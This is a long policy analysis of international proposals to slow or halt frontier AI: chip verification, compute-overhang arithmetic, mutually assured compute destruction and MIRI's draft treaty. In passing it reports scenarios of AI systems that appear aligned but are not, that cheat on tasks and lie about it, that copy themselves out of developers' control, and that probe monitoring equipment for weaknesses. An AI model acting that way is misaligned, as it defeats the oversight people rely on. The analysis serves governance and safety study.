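Finally, progress should be reversible. Chips would keep accumulating during the slowdown, and this compute overhang would make any renewed race faster than the original. The parties therefore agree that if the deal collapses, they will destroy the data centres built since it began.

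### Finding the chips and moving them

The two governments don't trust each other, so the agreement has to work even if each assumes the other is trying to cheat. They start with new chips, ordering the few firms that design or make advanced ones, such as Nvidia, Huawei and Taiwan's TSMC, to supply only licensed customers. Each government also sends inspectors to the other's factories. Alexander regards this as a tighter version of existing controls, with China joining the auditing.

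Next they locate the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Both estimates assume that AI chips stay concentrated in large data centres and that the sales records are reliable. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring compute, which would provide a check on other countries' declarations.

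The governments then move the chips they have found to licensed data centres ("whitesites" in the scenario), where the other side's auditors can inspect them. Other countries join on similar terms. They have little say over the rules, but in return for following them they get some of the data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Each government regulates its own companies and lets the others see the results, without a world AI regulator.

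### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector in a whitesite needs to know whether the chips are serving customers, which the agreement allows, or training a model beyond the agreed limit. MIRI lists several ways to find out. Data centres could keep logs of what their chips do, and auditors could repeat a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Auditors could also tell different kinds of work apart by measuring power use and data traffic from outside. A government is more likely to accept outside measurements because they don't expose the code, weights and training data, which may be secret.

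The monitoring would be cheap by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. But most of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take one to two years to get ready, and he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. If the work started only after the two presidents had reached an agreement, AI development would have to stop until the equipment was ready or continue unmonitored.

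For this reason, many supporters of a slowdown want governments to build the verification equipment now. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the July 2026 open letter from people at the AI companies asked the US government to support such tools. IFP recommends building one fully verifiable data centre and setting up federal research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Negotiators would learn much more about cost from a working site than from another estimate.

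*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats the level of certainty that monitoring must provide as a political choice, and argues that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. Under Plan A, inspectors can miss some chips, as long as those chips are too few to produce a dangerous AI before the open, supervised projects have learnt to build a safe one.

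### Could a covert project win?

The AI Futures Project calculates that if China or the United States kept the missing 1.5 per cent of its chips and used them to build the most powerful AI it could, it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Its best guess is that a covert project has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040.

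The 10 per cent figure depends on several assumptions. The team expects a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, even if the government behind it had prepared competently. It also assumes that the project would struggle to stay hidden for so long, and that monitoring would stop it from using the powerful AI systems that are legal for its research.

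In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are used for AI research. A reader in the AI Futures Project's thread was baffled that the secret project wouldn't reach superintelligence until about 2044, since by his reading the companies were only a year away when the pause began. The team answered that AI progress depends heavily on compute, and the project has very little.

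How long a covert project would take depends on how strongly research speed depends on compute. As a rough illustration, a project might have a thirtieth of a leading company's compute and work left that would take that company a year. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 30 years. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, it would need five and a half, and would finish in the mid-2030s, around the time everybody else was pausing. The team's estimate of more than ten years lies between the two. Anyone who thinks that good ideas matter more than big experiments should expect a covert project to move faster than the team estimates.

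Research transparency makes the problem harder because a covert project can read whatever the open ones publish. Partly for this reason, the agreement is meant to improve AI mainly through more computing power, which a secret project can't copy. The proposal also predicts that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and better privacy-preserving monitoring would make it possible to be very confident that no covert project existed. Neither was available in 2026, so this prediction is less reassuring than the compute estimate.

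### The moving ceiling and the efficient algorithm

In the early 2030s, the two countries start training more capable systems under a capability ceiling, an agreed limit that they raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the systems, in monitored data centres, and sell them worldwide. They have to make a convincing case that each system is safe.

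But a ceiling enforced through chips works only while powerful AI needs a lot of them. An early commenter on the scenario thought researchers would probably discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes has given a similar warning. If they are right, controls on giant data centres would delay superintelligence for a while, but the publication of such a method would then put it within reach of thousands of groups.

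The authors reply that they do try to slow the search for better methods. A company that must publish its discoveries can't profit from them for long, so it has less reason to look for them, and regulators steer developers towards scaling up compute instead. They also think radically new designs rarely work well with far less compute than the leading systems use. Researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success. Another commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing.

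That answer is reasonable for the average discovery, but a single exception would be enough for the objection to hold. The human brain shows that it is possible to learn from far fewer examples than AI does. Kokotajlo himself considers AI's need for so many examples the most plausible remaining obstacle to progress, although he doubts it will hold back the automation of AI research. Someone who removed that obstacle during the slowdown would be doing what the commenter fears.

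The argument about incentives also has a weakness, because companies might still race to make discoveries so they can use them first, and researchers like publishing for its own sake. According to a comment in the thread, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, found this objection compelling when podcast hosts raised it, and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mostly on regulation.

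Another commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two this way. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and its AI seems a little smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, some of whom are busy with environmental complaints about a data centre. By the time it makes progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better product. He trusted governments much more to control chips and the machines that make them, because those are physical objects.

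This debate produced two alternatives. The first commenter wanted penalties for spreading advanced AI research, security clearances for researchers, and Chinese and American officials posted in each other's laboratories. Others replied that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could secretly use it, and that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. The authors said they were open to a stricter version if there were political will for it and someone could limit the harm. A Lightcone employee, whose organization helped to produce the scenario, instead proposed accepting that algorithms will improve and restricting the supply of chips much more tightly, which might gain 15 to 30 years in many of the futures he considered.

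In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concedes that such an agreement would work only for a limited time. Chips and methods improve every year, and mutual inspection stops working once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI. This is one of his reasons for aiming for a delay of about a decade rather than a much longer one.

### What happens during the pause

By the mid-2030s, AI is about as good as the best human experts, and the United States and China pause further increases in its capability. Companies can still make more copies of their existing systems. Safety during the pause depends mainly on keeping these systems in secured and closely monitored data centres.

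Development would stop here because such systems are capable enough to help solve alignment and, if the plan is right, still weak enough for people to control. Kokotajlo expects the early ones to be somewhat misaligned. Their training might, for example, make them sometimes dishonest. Researchers would change the training, see what difference it made, and develop better ways to find out what the systems were thinking. He thinks a couple of years of this, with huge investment and the freedom to start again with a new design, could produce honest and cooperative AI, though nobody could prove that it would stay that way in every situation.

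Kokotajlo would then put an enormous number of these systems to work on a stronger solution. They might develop new mathematics, or replace today's neural networks with designs that people can understand from the ground up. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could do so in a few.

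The plan depends heavily on that workforce being honest. According to Kokotajlo, MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail before it gets that far, because somebody will approve a system that only appears aligned. The extra time makes this mistake less likely but doesn't give anyone a reliable test for it.

Another critic in the AI Futures Project's thread couldn't take seriously the idea that people would still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of human-level AI systems. The reply was that people can extend the pause if they can control AI at top-expert level but alignment takes longer than expected, and that if control fails sooner, they should have paused at a lower capability level. This is a good answer as long as people notice the problem in time, which the critic doubts.

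If all goes well, by about 2040 the parties are confident enough in some AI systems to give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected or appointed leaders still decide policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them as part of a coup. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander says that it comes this quickly mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should let them wait.

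Kokotajlo isn't confident that any of this will happen. Even if the world adopts Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent, about twice the takeover risk that Greenblatt gave for his own Plan A. Larsen acknowledges in a list of research topics that the AI Futures Project still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

### An economy that doubles every year

Plan A slows AI development but still involves very fast economic growth. GDP grows by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, which would double the economy in under 14 months. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post, world GDP rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, which works out at an average of 70 per cent a year.

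Kokotajlo bases these numbers on growth in the number of workers. An AI as good as the best human experts is, economically, an extra worker. The human workforce grows by a few per cent a year at most, but the number of AI workers grows as fast as factories can produce chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. At first, AI workers are too small a part of the economy to make much difference. Once they outnumber people and can also do physical work, the whole economy grows almost as fast as the number of AI workers.

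The governments in the story find this too destabilising and use tradable permits for compute and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. Unequal growth would also be a military threat. Alexander calculates that if the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow ninefold within ten years. The parties therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

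Income from the permits helps pay for a citizens' dividend, which people need because by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. This is a 64-fold increase in two years, far more than annual doubling of the economy would explain. Alexander attributes the increase to rising compute production, because the government ties the payment to it. Kokotajlo thinks people would be pleased with the money but might find the social changes "bewildering and scary".

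Most economists expect nothing like this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47 per cent chance to moderate progress by 2030, with AI that could complete five-day coding tasks and partly run research laboratories. The survey also asked what would happen if AI advanced extremely rapidly by 2030. In that case, according to results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), annual growth in 2050 would be 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2025, and 55 per cent of adults would still be in the labour force. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent, according to Shenk's *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), so even the highest is well below 85 per cent.

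Since the survey told people to assume rapid progress, doubts about AI's abilities can't explain the whole gap. People also disagree about whether something else will hold the economy back once AI is very capable. In a standard textbook model, doubling every input except land, minerals and permits raises output by 87 per cent if those fixed inputs earn a tenth of national income and firms can easily substitute other inputs for them. If firms need them in fixed proportion to other inputs, output doesn't rise at all. Kokotajlo's population argument assumes something close to the first case.

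One commenter on the scenario asked what would happen if electricity, chip factories or robots fell behind. The authors replied that these constraints are real but not tight enough to prevent the growth they describe, and that a company close to automating AI research is probably close to building capable robots too. A reader with long experience in industry disagreed. He wrote that folding sheet metal is extremely hard for machine learning, even though it sounds basic, and that new factories have to wait for permits and raw materials however clever their designers are. If he founded a robotics company today, he would expect it to mature in about 2040.

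The growth figures look too high, or at least too early. Nobody has shown that robots can build and run factories without people, and the scenario requires them to do so on a vast scale within about seven years. Defenders of the plan reply that AI research should be slowed even if robots and growth lag behind the scenario, because the danger comes from AI that can outthink people. Such a system could exist in a data centre while the economy was growing at 5 per cent.

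However, slower growth would make the plan harder to sell. Alexander hopes that people who want rapid technological progress will accept Plan A because it promises triple-digit growth and a cure for cancer by 2035. Governments would also offer the public a dividend to make up for lost jobs. If growth were 5 per cent, far more people would probably keep their jobs, but there would be much less money to share, and impatient voters, companies and smaller countries would have less reason to put up with ten years of inspections.

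## What happens if the agreement breaks down

A slowdown that lasts ten years has to survive several changes of leadership and probably a few crises. Scott Alexander gives two discouraging precedents in Astral Codex Ten. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. The AI Futures Project has published estimates of how long Plan A would hold, and doesn't assume the deal would last. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would resume racing with far more chips than before, and the second race would be faster than the first.

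### The arithmetic of an overhang

Once AI does the research, the extra chips in this compute overhang can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

Tom Davidson estimates how large the effect might be in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). He uses growth rates from the AI Futures Project, which expects the world's stock of compute to multiply by about 5 each year from 2030 to 2033, and by 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034. At those rates, the stock would reach roughly 100 times its original level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The early rate is high but not absurd. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although one company's spending can easily grow faster than the world's stock of chips.

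Davidson also reports that the AI Futures Project expects every tenfold rise in compute to speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. A hundredfold rise would therefore make the explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a 10,000-fold rise would make it 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

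The fivefold figure is a guess, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave a lower one in August, when he told Lawfare that ten times the compute might make research about three times as fast. If each tenfold rise multiplies speed by *f*, then *C* times the compute multiplies it by *f* to the power of log₁₀ *C*, so a small change in *f* makes a large difference by 2040:

| Speed gain from 10 times the compute | A one-year explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
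|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times (Kokotajlo in August) | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times (Davidson's example) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10 times (fully proportional) | 4 days | 53 minutes |

These figures assume that every part of the research speeds up equally. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that this can't happen, because if researchers have to wait a week to see whether something worked, extra chips won't shorten the week. If one month of the original year was spent waiting like this, the explosion would take 43 days with everything else going 25 times as fast, and still take 31 days at 625 times. The first hundredfold increase in compute would then account for nearly all of the reduction in time. An explosion that lasts a day is therefore hard to believe, but one that lasts a month would still leave governments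 very little time to react.

The chips of 2030 may also be unable to support an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly without new hardware. If the objection is right, a slowdown during which the world's chips multiplied could enable an explosion that would otherwise never have happened. The overhang should worry optimists about AI more than pessimists. Davidson points out that someone who thinks the default path is 99 per cent likely to end in extinction loses little by making the explosion faster, whereas someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent because compute is scarce has much more to lose.

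Under Plan A, banned methods would accumulate along with chips, because companies publish new methods and the participating governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using all the banned methods almost at once. By then, many more companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to try.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. Under this arrangement, called mutually assured compute destruction, each country can destroy the AI data centres that the other has built since the deal began. Older data centres are exempt, so the two countries would return to roughly their starting positions.

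The new American chips would stop working unless they received regular encrypted permission from China, and the Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. In case someone bypassed this control, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo calls this placement of data centres "very dumb" and non-technical, which he considers an advantage. If war broke out, each side could quickly seize the other's sites, and the owners would rather destroy their own machines than let the enemy have them.

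Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this fail-safe, but with more risk. He thinks frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if the deal collapsed and inspections ended. Losing some buildings in Mongolia and Canada would be less dangerous than bombing targets in Virginia or Guizhou. The scheme differs from mutual sabotage without an agreement because the parties consent to it beforehand and prepare the sites.

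Some critics have questioned the locations. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post noted that Mongolia's grid supplies about 2 gigawatts, perhaps twice what one frontier training run uses. The team replied that developers would build new power stations alongside the data centres. Another critic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Washington had chosen Canada because it was a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if the economics worked out.

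### Acting in time

The threat to destroy a violator's compute works only if a government notices the violation quickly, can destroy the compute quickly, and is willing to do so. Davidson doubts that any of these conditions would be met.

In Davidson's account, a party that planned to cheat would first compromise the monitoring equipment and begin a secret intelligence explosion. It would keep copying the resulting models and discoveries to a safe place, so that it would still have a head start if it lost its data centres. How quickly the other side must notice depends on how long the explosion takes (see the arithmetic above). Inspectors who need three days to confirm their suspicions are probably quick enough if it takes six weeks, but too slow if it takes 14 hours.

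By the mid-2030s the cheat would also have millions of expert-level AI systems to search the monitoring equipment for weaknesses. Davidson suggests AI systems everywhere should refuse this kind of work, but he admits that people trying to strengthen the equipment need to look for the same weaknesses. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post thought small, deniable violations were more likely than a dramatic exit. He noted that Plan A sets a numerical standard for finding chips, but none for how much forbidden research someone could hide inside permitted activity.

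Even after a prompt warning, the data centres might be hard to destroy. The violator could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and it could disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson would therefore ban countries from keeping military forces near their own data centres or the countries that host them.

The location of data centres also becomes a problem when a third power catches up. Suppose Europe put some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest, so it couldn't stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

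### The will to carry it out

Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually respond to a violation by destroying the other side's data centres. If Beijing discovered an American violation in 2038, destroying the American data centres would mean losing its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since otherwise a heavily automated economy could quickly replace the lost data centres. By then, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy in both countries. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips, and the companies opposing this destruction would have far more to lose.

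Enforcing the agreement wouldn't even improve China's chances in the race. The Americans would already be ahead and could have saved their discoveries. In Plan A, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. In the protected reserves, which match holdings before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent and China has 8 per cent. China would therefore go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

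Beijing would therefore need to be very afraid of the intelligence explosion itself. If destroying the data centres and factories lowered the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the catastrophe would have to be more than ten times as bad as the economic loss to justify it. A government that expected misaligned AI to kill everyone could easily accept that loss, but one that had begun to doubt the danger, perhaps after eight years without incident and a change of leadership, might deliberate for a few days and miss its chance to act.

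If neither side carried out the threat, China would enter the new race in a much stronger position than it has today, with more compute and access to all the published methods. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, but he still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

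The name comes from mutually assured destruction, but Davidson argues that the nuclear logic would discourage governments from enforcing the agreement. Russia and the United States don't attack each other because each expects retaliation. If destroying data centres also brings retaliation, each government has the same reason to leave the other's data centres alone, even after a violation. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, whereas Plan A needs a government that is ready to attack first when another country has broken a rule but hasn't attacked it.

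*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that evidence of a violation would be ambiguous, a problem Wildeford also sees in mutual sabotage. Instead of a radar warning, governments would have an uncertain conclusion from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. The critic also expects governments to worry that a rival would use the threat for other purposes. China might decide that it could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips because it depended on them less than America did, or an unstable American president might destroy them on impulse. Mowshowitz quotes a related point from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that between two and five actors would each be able to start a "global compute winter". Buterin nevertheless preferred this to giving a few actors the power to cut off people they disliked while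 exempting themselves.

The objection about ambiguity is weaker here than it is against sabotage without an agreement, because Plan A has inspectors. Everyone can see when a country expels them or its data centres stop reporting, which is how the breakdown Kokotajlo describes begins. But inspectors give a much less clear signal when a country stays in the deal and tests its limits, or when experts disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous.

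In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo makes a different comparison that gives the plan some support. Nuclear weapons very rarely endanger the country that owns them, whereas misaligned AI could turn on its makers. Governments that believed this would have a reason to keep the agreement even if they expected to get away with breaking it. But that reason disappears if a government stops believing misaligned AI would endanger it, which is when deterrence matters most.

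Davidson suggests that governments could get round human hesitation by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it is alarming because the evidence of a violation is ambiguous. A false alarm could destroy most of two economies, and governments would have to give AI that decision while they were still trying to find out whether they could trust it.

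### Disputes short of destruction

Most disagreements wouldn't justify destroying anything, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle them. In its example, taken from the scenario itself, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI pick up new skills on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because they judge a model's safety by testing it before release, and a model that kept learning could change afterwards. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

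The critic thinks an agreement is supposed to replace this sort of bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Without rules for settling disputes, the parties would regularly face standoffs like the Cuban missile crisis. The critic thinks these rules are missing because there are only two main parties, so nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

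Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He said he would gladly adopt a better system, but argued that research transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise everything else. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make the deal harder to sign, because a leader would be trading a vague, uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple the economy at will.

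In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the cooperation between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War, which suggests what muddling through might look like. Officials didn't trust each other and their governments were still spying on each other, but they stayed in constant contact and planned together. Hundreds of officials on each side could probably settle many technical disputes before they reached a president. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that both could see, and their cooperation lasted about four years. The critic is right that Plan A needs more than this. A sensible start would be to add penalties between a complaint and total destruction, such as denying permission to the chips in one disputed data centre for a week.

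### More chips or better software

The overhang would be smaller if the world stopped building so many chips. Plan A holds back software and lets AI improve mainly through more hardware. Davidson's alternative would ban new data centres and chip factories and raise capability slowly through better software.

The AI Futures Project prefers hardware because plentiful compute lets developers keep models that reason in readable text, and because a covert project can copy an idea but not a hundred million chips. Davidson accepts both points and calls the first "a big deal", but answers that people will eventually have to learn to align unreadable systems and could do so with help from weaker, readable ones. Licensed projects could limit leaks by improving their security, choosing methods that work only at very large scale, and designing their software to run badly on other hardware.

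Restricting chips would slow software progress too, since researchers need them for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) illustrates this with a scenario based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows but doesn't stop. In that scenario, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper also estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. At that rate, two years of software progress would equal a twelvefold increase in chips, so governments would still have to control software even if they froze hardware.

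Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either. He argues for starting with software because it keeps more options open. Over time, governments will learn whether they can detect violations quickly, find every covert project and keep new methods from leaking. If they start with software and find that they can't align the unreadable models, they can build more data centres, although this would take a while. If they start with hardware and find that they can't enforce the threat of destruction, they will have to demolish data centres and factories worth a fortune, which hardly anyone will want to do.

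This is a good argument about chips, but software is more permanent than it assumes. A government can demolish a data centre, however reluctantly, but it can't make thousands of researchers forget an efficient training method. If the world started with software and later switched to hardware, it would be adding chips to methods that already got more out of each one. Covert projects would also matter more. When a commenter proposed dismantling the chip industry, the AI Futures Project replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a decisive one in a world where nobody else had many.

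Starting with software therefore keeps options open only if governments can keep the important discoveries secret, which conflicts with Plan A's commitment to publish research. Starting with hardware depends on governments being willing to destroy much of their own wealth at short notice. They have some experience of keeping technical secrets, with mixed results, but almost no experience of destroying their own wealth in this way.

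## A halt on frontier AI development

A halt restricts both chips and software until the world has met stated conditions, while people keep using existing AI systems. Plan A restricts software but lets the number of chips grow, and Davidson proposes the reverse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty in fifteen articles from MIRI's governance team, is the most detailed version of a halt.

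In its first month, a halt would look like several other policies that also stop large training runs. Even Plan A begins with a pause on new training. The policies differ in what ends the stop. Under a slowdown, capability soon starts rising again below an agreed ceiling. A temporary pause ends on a set date or when a limited task, such as writing safety rules, is finished. Unlike a permanent ban, a halt has conditions for ending, but nobody knows whether meeting them would take three years or fifty.

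A pause in development could lead to a longer moratorium. Barnett and Scher imagine an emergency, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control. Governments would deal with the immediate danger, pause development for months or a few years while they set up inspections, and then impose a moratorium that might last decades.

### The off switch

Barnett and Scher see too little political support for a halt today, so they mainly ask governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build one without agreeing that they will ever need it. A government worried about terrorists but not about misaligned AI would want much of the same monitoring. The switch could also be used to close one reckless project, to stop frontier development everywhere, or for something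 in between.

The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls preparing to restrain AI "building the brakes". It is aimed at people who admit that humanity might survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, but who don't prepare for it. The essay argues that these people are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

Much of the design is still missing. Barnett and Scher list as open questions whether a US president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, who should have the authority to do it, and how many false alarms would be acceptable to avoid acting too late. The switch would also need protection, because a hacker or a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other people's systems. As one way to begin, the MIRI draft suggests that Washington and Beijing make a joint declaration and fund research on verification. They would then tell each other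 in confidence about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs, before agreeing to any binding limits.

An off switch could also stop working while governments wait to use it. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and if the model is good enough at AI research, people can use it to advance AI with whatever chips they have. Barnett and Scher ask how far such models could spread before a halt became impossible, but have no answer yet. Governments that build the switch but delay using it may therefore lose the option without realizing it.

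### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The draft treaty limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
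| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limits are strict enough that no developer could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could still use DeepSeek-V3 and the 50 to 100 other models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, inspected sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours, so inspectors would start with the largest sites. The plan would put clusters of more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring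 on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register everything, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters.

Inspectors would look for heavy electricity use to find hidden sites. They might visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as a large data centre, to make sure nobody has converted one. Smuggled chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

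Inspectors would monitor the chips much as they would under Plan A, and could also limit how the chips are connected. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so slow cables between them would make training impractical. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A technical body would run the inspections and, in an emergency, could immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days. Any member state could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. To make up for this,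 the draft relies on both governments' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

### Research, outsiders and the way out

The treaty would also ban or control research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Verifying the limits on research would require keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and think only a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these staff, follow where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research.

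Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to deal with countries that don't join. Those countries couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to buy most other modern chips, though they could still rent monitored computing power from members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

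If any country, member or not, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, the treaty's other members would first try diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review the action, and the other members would have promised not to treat it as aggression if it was justified. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not have made that promise. Barnett and Scher must therefore be assuming that nearly every important country has joined when they rate the risk of war under a halt as low.

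A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention shared kill switches and data centres in third countries, similar to those in Plan A, as stronger safeguards negotiators could add.

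The draft leaves the terms for resuming development open. The conditions it suggests include a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse, and a single cautious project that the whole world can monitor. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power. Changes to the treaty need the Council's consensus, so either superpower could keep the halt going after the other thought the conditions had been met. With conditions this vague, the halt could become permanent even if nobody had chosen a permanent ban.

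### Why stop before anything goes wrong?

Supporters of a halt argue first that present methods won't produce an aligned superintelligence. Developers shape a model's goals only indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and they can't tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues note that much easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie about it. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

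The best objection is that AI could do the missing research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need good reason to believe that the systems were honest, or that people could get useful work out of dishonest ones. This is a good argument against relying on automated research during a race, but it leaves open how people would solve alignment during a halt, when they would have plenty of time but no models much better than today's to study or to help them. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment alone in ten years, which gives him a reason to prefer Plan A.

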